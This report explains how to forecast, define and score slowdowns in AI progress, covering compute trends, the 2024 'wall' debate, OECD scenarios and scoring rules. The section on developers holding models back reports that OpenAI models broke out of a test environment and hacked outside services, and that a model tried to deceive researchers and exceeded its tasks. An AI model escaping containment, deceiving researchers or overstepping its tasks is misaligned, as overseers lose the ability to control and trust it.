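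A slowdown across several developers at once suggests a shared cause, such as a chip shortage or a training method that has stopped producing gains. One company can have a bad year because a training run failed or key staff left, but if three leading developers each had an independent one-in-four chance of such a year, all three would have one together only once in 64 years on average. The forecaster still has to identify the shared cause, because a chip shortage would probably end, while gains from the training method might not return.

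### Compute and spending

The inputs to AI development are the causes that outsiders can measure best. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), compiles estimates of how fast these inputs have grown. The computing power (compute) used to train leading models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010. Hardware performance per dollar improves by only about 30% a year, so most of that growth came from larger budgets. Better algorithms also halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which is equivalent to having 2.8 times as much compute each year.

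As a rough estimate from these figures, if training budgets stopped growing, compute would rise 1.3-fold a year instead of fourfold. Compute adjusted for better algorithms would rise 3.7-fold a year instead of 11.3-fold. If capability increases with the logarithm of this adjusted compute, progress would slow by 46%, close to the lasting halving in the example. The slowdown would be larger if algorithms improved more slowly without growing compute to test them on, but researchers disagree about whether they would.

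A freeze in budgets would suggest that a slowdown will last, while a data centre opening a year late would suggest a temporary lull. Spending plans can provide early evidence because companies have to commit money well before they can train a model on the new hardware. Hobbs and colleagues cite a 2025 projection that the five highest-spending American companies would invest a combined 736 billion dollars in 2025 and 2026. Such totals also include data centres for serving customers, so they can keep rising after investment in training has levelled off.

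The compute used to train models to reason had been growing roughly tenfold a year from a small base, but it cannot exceed the total compute available for training. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that it would reach that limit in 2026. After that it could grow only about fourfold a year, which is 40% slower on a logarithmic scale. A low year in 2026 or 2027 would therefore be more likely to reflect a lasting slowdown than an equally low year in 2025. But reasoning is only one source of progress, and the ECI record was roughly on its trend line in September 2026.

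Total training compute may be able to keep growing at its current pace until about 2030, when electricity is likely to become the first serious limit. A training run of the projected size could need about 6 gigawatts, compared with about 20 gigawatts for all American data centres in 2024, when the estimate was made. On this evidence, the yearly risk of a slowdown rises as 2030 approaches, whereas under Lindy's Law it falls as the trend gets older. A forecaster who trusts the estimates of inputs such as electricity should use them instead of Lindy's Law.

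### The "wall" of late 2024

In November 2024, many people in the industry thought progress was slowing. The Information had reported that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on its predecessor much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 (recounted in Persuasion's *Will Artificial Intelligence Hit a Wall?*). AFP's *Is AI's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* (2024) described a growing belief in Silicon Valley that breakthroughs might be slowing. A week later, Sparks's *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* (2024) described mounting evidence that the era of exponential growth might be ending.

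The case for a lasting slowdown was mainly about pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text from a huge collection. Developers had relied for years on scaling up this stage. Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about a hundred times as much compute as the last, so smaller gains would be hard to justify to investors. The supply of new text on the web was also growing more slowly than the training sets. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and a leading advocate of scaling, said that the age of scaling was over and that everyone was looking for the next thing.

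Others thought this conclusion was too hasty. *Is AI progress slowing down?* called it premature to declare model scaling dead. The think tank CFG argued that pretraining was only one stage of model development, and that later training and methods used while a model answers were both advancing rapidly. It compared AI to the car industry about fifteen years earlier, when combustion engines were improving more slowly but the first hybrids and electric cars were arriving.

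The heads of the AI companies also denied that there was a wall, though they had a financial interest in doing so. TIME quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that critics had raised similar objections at every stage of scaling. OpenAI's Sam Altman posted "there is no wall" in reply to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who said his predictions of diminishing returns had come true. But *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* quotes Amodei as saying that progress could stop at any time and that he wondered about it with each new model.

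The technology that kept progress going was already public, as OpenAI had released o1-preview and o1-mini two months earlier. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* noted that the company saw its work on o1 as one way to speed up again. By the ECI, which Epoch AI calculated later, o1-mini had already set a new record and the full o1 set another in December, so the record had no slow year. The reports were about the return on one input, and forecasters who applied them to AI as a whole were wrong within weeks.

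It is less clear whether pretraining itself had stopped producing gains. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Hobbs and colleagues note that users did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o, even though its output cost 15 times as much, but it scored substantially higher than earlier models on a range of benchmarks. Late in 2025, Google said that better pretraining had contributed to Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI said the same about GPT-5.2. According to Fortune (2025), Google's statement surprised people who had believed that such gains were largely exhausted. The slowdown looks more temporary than permanent, but the companies did not disclose how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

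Marcus had a better case the first time, in March 2022, when he wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall. The ECI record then rose slowly for almost two years. If those early scores are right, the slowdown he noticed was real but temporary.

Reports of disappointing models should have changed a forecast only moderately, because they also appear in normal years. Suppose they appear in 80% of years with a real slowdown and 40% of years without one. They would then raise the probability of a slowdown from 25% to 40%, but they would not change the odds that a real slowdown was lasting rather than temporary. To judge that, it would have been more useful to ask whether a new method was already producing results.

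A new method does not always arrive in time. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound. AI had a successor to pretraining ready in 2024, but one case is weak evidence of how often a successor will be ready.

### When developers hold models back

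A public record can also stop rising because a developer delays a model, as OpenAI did several times in 2026. It had already delayed GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking ability (The Next Web, 2026). In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying, "we temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

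GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. Later that month, a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026) after an 11-day pause (ANI, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

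OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. But in internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

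OpenAI's most advanced line had no public update for 75 days. Most models have led the ECI for less time than that, but o1 led it for longer. The overall record may have risen during those 75 days if another developer's model passed GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of multistep professional work, but a company's claim about one test is not enough to tell whether the record has returned to its trend line.

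The direct effect of these decisions was probably small. Even if all progress had stopped during the two training pauses, which together lasted 25 days, the loss at 14 ECI points a year would be about one point. Moving the October release to 17 November delayed it by 17 to 47 days, or up to 1.8 points at the same rate. A year-end series would not show that delay, because GPT-6.2 Astra was still released before 31 December. If the release had slipped by another 45 days, the 2026 value would have excluded the model's entire contribution, and the year could have looked like a slowdown.

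These figures leave out slower research between the pauses. OpenAI said in August that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A forecaster outside OpenAI can't quantify these delays, but they could matter more than the pauses.

If every new model comes out two months late, the record score rises at the same rate as before but stays about 2.3 ECI points below its old trend line, which is a level shift. The slope falls only if the delays keep growing, for example because each generation needs more safety work than the last. GPT-6.1 Astra gives some reason to expect growing delays, because its ability to work without human help made it promising but also gave it more opportunity to exceed its instructions.

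Unreleased models can help distinguish these cases. If a company's internal models keep improving while its public ones do not, its release policy is causing the slowdown. For example, Anthropic's own version of the ECI rose faster after October 2025 with unreleased models included. But companies choose which internal results to publish, and an unreleased model's expected performance is weaker evidence than a measured score.

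Some deliberate slowdowns could last. According to Bloomberg, both OpenAI and Anthropic have said that it would make sense to pace AI development, although competition between them pushes them to move faster. If they agreed on a slower pace and kept to it, the public record of scores would show a lasting trend break that forecasts of compute and algorithms could not have predicted.

### The OECD's four scenarios as data

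Hobbs and colleagues describe four ways AI could develop by 2030. Progress could stall if current methods reach fundamental limits or investment collapses. It could slow as the easy improvements run out. It could continue at its recent pace, or accelerate as AI systems help to build their successors. They turn each scenario into a rule for the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. For software tasks, the starting length is 137 minutes and the starting doubling time is seven months. If the first doubling takes seven months, these rules determine how many doublings occur each year.

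| Scenario | Rule for task length | Doublings in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Software tasks by mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Plateau at double the starting length | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Doubling time stays the same | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 24 days |
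| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 4.1 | Over a month |

The last three scenarios are almost identical in the first year. Task lengths under "progress continues" are 1.7 times as long as under "progress slows" after two years, and three times as long after three. METR's estimates for single models are often uncertain by a factor of two or more, so a forecaster might need about three years of data to tell these two scenarios apart. This gradual slowdown is harder to detect than the sudden halving in the three-way example because the rate takes about two years to fall by half.

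The last column is easy to misread because Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes. That is about 730 hours, or more than four months of full-time work. On the same basis, 24 days is about 580 hours.

The scenarios use evidence up to October 2025, and later results already contradict the stall scenario for software tasks. In that scenario, progress would level off at about 4.6 hours, or about 7 hours after adjusting for METR's change of tasks. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is more than twice that. Progress could still stall at a higher level, and the paper mentions that rapid progress could continue until 2027 and then plateau.

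The seven-month doubling time is also an outdated baseline. METR's estimates of the doubling time for models released from 2024 onwards are about half that. If that faster pace halved, horizons would double every six to seven months, and a forecaster using the OECD's table would still classify this as "progress continues".

Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities for the scenarios, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict the rate of progress. The scenarios therefore can't supply the prior for a Bayesian calculation. A forecaster can still use them in place of the calculation's hypotheses if he or she updates the starting point and assigns the probabilities before the next score arrives.

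## Stating slowdown forecasts and scoring them

Two people could look at the same scores and disagree about whether the forecast "AI progress will slow down in 2027" came true. One might compare the latest gain with the previous year's, and the other with the average since 2020. To learn from the result, a forecaster has to specify the measure and its edition, the baseline period, how far the yearly gain must fall and for how long, and how to score the forecast if the benchmark saturates or its owner revises it, all before the scores arrive.

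### How safety policies define a change of pace

AI companies' safety policies already contain rules of this kind for accelerations. They set thresholds for how much AI may speed up AI research before stronger safeguards apply. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. OpenAI's is a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Google DeepMind describes its threshold only as progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

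Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, combined these into one test that outsiders could check. A company crosses the threshold if its models improve at five times the baseline rate or faster for at least three months. The rate is

r = (C₂ − C₁)/(t₂ − t₁),

where C₂ and t₂ are the ECI score and release date of the company's newest record-setting model, and C₁ and t₁ belong to an earlier one, at least three months older. The company crosses the threshold if r/r₀ ≥ 5, where r₀ is the baseline rate.

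Anterola and colleagues tried the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, had scored 145, so the rate was 43.6 points a year. Their baseline was the 16 points that Anthropic gained in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or 16.4 a year. The ratio is 2.66, well below 5. They read the scores off a chart, and an error of one point in each could put the ratio anywhere from 2.1 to 3.4, but the verdict would be the same throughout that range. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which uses different benchmarks, so they aren't comparable with Epoch AI's.

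The baseline covers a fixed period because, if it moved forward with the data, a continuous acceleration would raise the baseline too, and the ratio might never reach 5 however fast progress became. The same problem applies to slowdowns. If the rate falls by 15% every year, each year looks only slightly worse than the last, but after five years the rate is 44% of what it was.

Whether progress has halved can depend on the baseline period. Anterola and colleagues would accept either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone. The ECI record rose by about 8 points a year before the break in April 2024 and has risen by 14 a year since September 2024. Half the earlier rate is 4 points a year, and half the later rate is 7. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year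 since August 2025, and half that rate is 8.2. If the rate fell to 8 points a year, progress would have halved by OpenAI's baseline but not by Epoch AI's.

Vague wording can cause disputes even when the baseline is clear. METR estimates Anthropic's recent speed-up at 1.9 times, but the interval includes values above and below 2, so it's unclear whether the speed-up counts as a doubling. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic's threshold seemed to have been crossed already (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors). A rule should specify whether only the central estimate or the whole interval has to pass the threshold.

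### Turning the rule around

Three months without a new record are quite normal. Reversing the inequality to declare a slowdown when the rate drops to a fifth of the baseline for three months would therefore produce frequent false alarms.

Anterola and colleagues chose three months because progress at five times the normal rate for that long puts the company one year's normal progress ahead of its old trend, the same lead it would gain from a year at twice the normal rate. A slowdown can't open a gap that large in three months, because even a complete halt takes a year to put the series one year's progress behind, and a halving takes two.

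The equivalence is also inexact. A company that doubles its pace for a year satisfies Anthropic's wording, but the harmonized test would miss it because its pace never reaches five times the baseline in any three months, even though its gain would be just as large. A slowdown rule based only on large drops would likewise miss a moderate fall that lasted for years.

Unlike the acceleration rule, a slowdown question also needs fixed dates on which someone checks the record, whether or not it has changed. That rule calculates a rate whenever a company releases a better model. If progress stalls, there may be no better model, so nobody would calculate the low rate.

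The question also has to specify which models count. According to Zvi, including recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. But outsiders can rarely check internal results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Released models are a safer basis, although the answer will then depend partly on release policy.

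### A complete question

The following question applies these points to the ECI:

*Will the best released AI models improve markedly more slowly in 2027 and 2028 than they did from September 2024 to the end of 2026?*

1. The measure is the highest ECI score of any model that the public could use on a given day, free or paid. A model counts from the day its tested version became available.
2. All scores, old and new, come from the first edition of the index that Epoch AI publishes on or after 1 April 2029.
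3. The baseline rate is the slope of a straight line fitted by least squares to every record set between 1 September 2024 and 31 December 2026.
4. The gain for a year is the average daily record from October to December, minus the same average one year earlier.
5. The answer is yes if the average of the 2027 and 2028 gains is at most 75% of the baseline rate, and the 2028 gain alone is also at most 75% of it. Otherwise it is no.
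6. The cause does not matter. A slowdown that companies choose counts in full.
7. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind may have released a model before December 2028 that it calls its most capable, but that still has no score. In that case the answer waits for the first edition after 1 October 2029. If the score is still missing then, the question is void.
8. The question is also void if Epoch AI stops publishing the index or drops the models that set the baseline.

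The second and third clauses fix the baseline period but leave its rate to be recalculated. If Epoch AI shifts the scale or stretches it evenly, the ratio of later gains to the baseline stays the same, but a fixed figure of 14 points would no longer be comparable.

Averaging over three months reduces the effect of release dates. Moving o1's release by fifteen days changed the year-end record for 2024 by 6.2 points, but would have changed the October–December average by only about 1 point.

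The condition on 2028 alone is meant to exclude temporary lulls. If progress stopped completely in 2027 and returned to 14 points a year in 2028, the two-year average would be 7, half the baseline. Without the condition, the answer would be yes even though the old rate had returned.

The cutoff is 75% because a cutoff of 50% would miss many halvings. If the true rate were exactly half the baseline, noise would push the measured average above 50% about half the time. The table gives the chance of a yes for a baseline of 14 points, assuming yearly gains vary independently around the true rate.

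| What really happens | Chance of a yes, if gains have an SD of 3 | If the SD is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The rate stays the same | 3% | 11% |
| The rate halves in 2027, then recovers | 11% | 21% |
| The rate halves for good | 86% | 71% |

A two-year lull would give the same answer as a lasting halving. Anyone who needs to tell them apart can add a second question about 2029 and 2030, but will have to wait until 2031 for the answer.

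The last two clauses make the question void because either answer could be unfair. If it resolved as no, people who had bet against a slowdown would gain just because nobody could measure one.

### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

The two usual scores for a probability forecast are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. If f is the forecast probability of yes, and o is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the Brier score is (f − o)². The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave the actual outcome. Lower scores are better for both.

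| Forecast of a slowdown | Brier score if no | Brier score if yes | Log score if no | Log score if yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.040 | 0.640 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 5% | 0.003 | 0.903 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ mainly in how much they penalize near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. The Brier score can't exceed 1, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit, so a single confident mistake can outweigh years of good forecasts. This makes the logarithmic score useful if people will rely on the forecast to rule something out.

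Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Some natural-looking scores, such as the plain distance between f and o, lack this property. Suppose a forecaster believes that a slowdown has a 20% chance. Under the distance score, an honest forecast of 20% has an expected score of 0.32, while a forecast of 0% has a better one of 0.20, so the forecaster would do best to say that a slowdown won't happen. Under the Brier score, the honest forecast has the better expected score, 0.16 against 0.20. Nguyen and Fithian used proper scoring rules to compare their time horizons with METR's.

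A score also needs a reference forecast to compare it with. If past data suggest a 14% chance of a slowdown, a forecaster who always says 14% gets a Brier score of 0.02 in a year without one. Someone who says 20% gets 0.04, which looks excellent but is worse than the reference.

### Scoring a range

Many forecasts give percentiles rather than the probability of one event. Pinball loss scores each percentile separately. For a percentile τ, written as a share, with forecast q and outcome y, the loss is

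τ·(y − q) if y is at or above q, and (1 − τ)·(q − y) if y is below it.

An 80th percentile forecast should be too low only one time in five, so each hour by which it is too low adds four times as much to the penalty as each hour by which it is too high.

On 14 January 2026, for example, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. Her 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles were 15, 24 and 40 hours. She later explained on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the record was about five hours when she made the forecast, and that the long-run trend of slightly less than two doublings a year pointed to a little under 20 hours. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because recent doublings might have been faster.

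A fair baseline for a slowdown forecast is a plain extrapolation of the trend with its own range. Starting from 4.8 hours at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, the extrapolation reaches 20 hours at the end of 2026 if the doubling time is 196 days, and 47 hours if it is four months. For illustration, the table uses 0.7 and 1.4 times each extrapolation's median as its 20th and 80th percentiles. Each entry is the pinball loss in hours, averaged over the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles.

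| Forecast (20th, 50th, 80th percentile) | If the outcome is 20 hours | 40 hours | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (15, 24, 40) | 2.3 | 4.3 | 34.3 |
| Doubling every 196 days (14, 20, 28) | 0.9 | 8.3 | 38.3 |
| Doubling every four months (33, 47, 66) | 11.0 | 3.4 | 22.4 |

With an outcome of 40 hours, Cotra's loss is 0.2 × 25 = 5 for the 20th percentile, 0.5 × 16 = 8 for the median and 0 for the 80th percentile, an average of 4.3. Her forecast scores much better than the slow extrapolation and somewhat worse than the fast one. Whether she beat the trend depends on which extrapolation the scorer compares her with, so the scorer must also choose it in advance.

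Losses measured in hours also grow with the outcome, so one very long horizon would dominate a record of several years. Scoring the logarithms of the hours avoids this. Forecasters don't need to restate their forecasts, because the 80th percentile of the logarithm is the logarithm of the 80th percentile.

For a full probability distribution, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It adds up the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative probability F(x) and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

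CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx.

For a single-number forecast, the CRPS is the size of the error. Suppose two people forecast an ECI gain of 14 points with a bell curve, one with a standard deviation of 4 and the other with 1. If the gain is 8, their scores are 4.0 and 5.4, while a single-number forecast of 14 scores 6. If the gain is exactly 14, the scores are 0.9, 0.2 and 0. The narrower bell curve scores slightly better than the wider one when the forecast is right, but worse by a larger margin when there is a slowdown it didn't predict.

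### Cotra's forecast in December 2026

Cotra revised her forecast the month after making it, when METR estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. She no longer found it very plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks ten months later. Her new guess was a time horizon of over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. She gave no percentiles this time, so the new guess is hard to score.

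The latest evidence falls between the two forecasts. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. Naam cites Benjamin Todd, the founder of the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's version of the ECI to estimate horizons of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models.

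If a work week means 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra matched Cotra's 80th percentile with almost four months left in the year. At the reported pace, the record would reach about 85 hours by 31 December. Her January median now looks much too low, and her revised figure looks a little too high. But these figures are secondhand, and the published intervals for this quantity have been very wide. An outcome above the 80th percentile would not make her forecast bad, since one in five outcomes should fall there.

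METR might not have been able to settle the question. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the task suite nearly saturated, and only the lowest of Cotra's three percentiles was below METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements. METR could not have confirmed an outcome near her median with the old suite.

The longer tasks in METR's November update make the forecast scorable again, but they also change the quantity being forecast. The previous change of task suite raised GPT-5's measured time horizon by 55%. A shift of that size would raise a 24-hour horizon to 37 hours, close to Cotra's 80th percentile, without any change in the models.

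A year-end question also has to allow time for testing. METR needs at least one to two weeks per model and warns that it may skip some releases. Its list of recent models without a horizon has included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. GPT-6.2 Astra came out three days before the November update, and its horizon could decide the outcome. A better question would name the suite, count results published by the end of March, and specify how it resolves if the leading model has no result by then.

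### The Forecasting Research Institute's medians

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and forecasters with strong records. In spring 2026, its median forecasts for the 80% time horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time) were reportedly between 3 and 3.5 hours. METR's May estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was 3 hours and 6 minutes.

That is an excellent result for a forecast about May, but a warning sign for a forecast about the end of the year, since AI had reached the range with more than seven months to go. By the autumn the horizon had probably risen above the range. Naam puts the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks at 16 minutes, after adjustments, and says that a conversion from ECI scores gives a figure 33 times as long. That implies nearly nine hours on METR's kind of task, though this was not measured directly.

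In the chart that Naam published in November, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is 4 hours. The two values for this model fall on either side of 3.5 hours, so a forecast that the horizon would exceed 3.5 hours could be right or wrong depending on which source the scorer used.

The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so it has the practical advantage of staying within the range of the available tasks for longer. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon had passed the 16-hour limit when its 80% horizon was still around 3 or 4 hours.

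### Why a few years cannot rank forecasters

Slowdowns are rare, so it takes many forecasts to tell who is good at predicting them. Suppose the true chance of a slowdown is 15% every year, and one forecaster always says 15% while another always says 5%. The 5% forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.02 in a year without a slowdown and worse by 0.18 in a year with one. There is a 44% chance of five years with no slowdown, in which case the 5% forecaster scores better every year despite being less accurate about the risk. The expected gap between their average scores reaches twice its standard error only after about 200 independent yearly questions.

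Adding benchmarks helps less than it seems to, because they tend to rise and fall together. If outcomes on m benchmarks have a correlation of ρ within a year, they are worth about

m/(1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. With four benchmarks and a correlation of 0.6, five years supply 20 outcomes but only about 7 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of benchmarks would raise that to just over 8.

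The standard test for comparing two forecasters is the one that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It takes the difference in loss for each period, d, and asks whether the average difference is further from zero than chance would explain:

DM = d̄/√(V/n),

where d̄ is the average difference, V is its variance and n is the number of periods. Suppose a forecaster's errors over five years are 2, 3, 1, 4 and 2 points, and those of a trend extrapolation are 4, 3, 5, 3 and 6. The average errors are 2.4 and 4.2. The differences are 2, 0, 4, −1 and 4, with an average of 1.8 and a variance of 4.16, so DM is 1.97. The original test compares this with a bell curve and finds a p-value of just under 5%, which suggests that the forecaster really is better.

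But the bell curve is accurate only for long series. In 1997 David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a correction for short ones, which shrinks the statistic and compares it with Student's t distribution. Here the correction lowers the statistic to 1.77 and raises the p-value to 15%. With the same average gap and the same spread, the forecaster would need nine years of results to reach significance at the 5% level.

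The test also assumes that the differences in loss behave the same way throughout, but one method may be better in steady years and the other around a break. In that case, a sample without a break doesn't show which method would catch one. Two-year forecasts made every year overlap, so their errors are correlated, and five values are too few to estimate how strongly. Epoch AI's expanding-window forecasts have the same problem because many of them share the same later scores. Results from several benchmarks in the same year shouldn't be counted as independent observations either, so it is safest to average each forecaster's loss across the benchmarks and enter one difference per year.

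The test can discourage premature claims. If a method's advantage over a trend line disappears under the correction, it is too early to call the method better. Simulated series with known breaks are a more practical way to compare methods because a computer can produce thousands of them, but the results depend on how realistic the simulated noise is.

### Scoring warnings

Some forecasters issue a warning when they think a slowdown has begun, instead of giving a probability every year. A score for these warnings should count both false alarms and missed slowdowns, because a forecaster can avoid all false alarms by never warning, or all misses by always warning. It should also penalize delay, because a forecaster can avoid nearly every error of either kind by waiting until the slowdown is obvious.

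Missed breaks, late warnings and false alarms can be combined into one score by converting each into months. In a hypothetical set of ten series, four contain a lasting halving, with four years of data after each break. A missed break adds the full 48 months to the score, and a late warning adds the number of months between the break and the warning. A warning before the break counts as a false alarm. The penalty for a false alarm depends on what people do in response, so the table uses two values.

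| When the forecaster warns | Breaks caught | False alarms | Delay for each caught break | Total cost, if a false alarm costs 12 months | If it costs 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one low year | 4 of 4 | 3 | 12 months | 84 | 228 |
| After two low years | 3 of 4 | 1 | 24 months | 132 | 180 |
| Never | 0 of 4 | 0 | – | 192 | 192 |

Warning after one low year is best when false alarms do little harm, for example if a warning only leads to a closer look at the data. It is worse than never warning when false alarms do great harm, as they would to an investor who sells everything after a warning.

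A forecaster who has a probability for a lasting slowdown can use the same penalties to decide when to warn. A correct warning after one year saves 36 of the possible 48 months. If the penalty for a false alarm is F months, a warning is worthwhile when the probability of a lasting slowdown exceeds F/(F + 36), which is 25% when F is 12 and 63% when F is 60. In the three-way example with a standard deviation of 3, one low year raised the probability of a lasting halving to 50%. That justifies a warning if F is 12, but if F is 60 the forecaster should wait for the second year.
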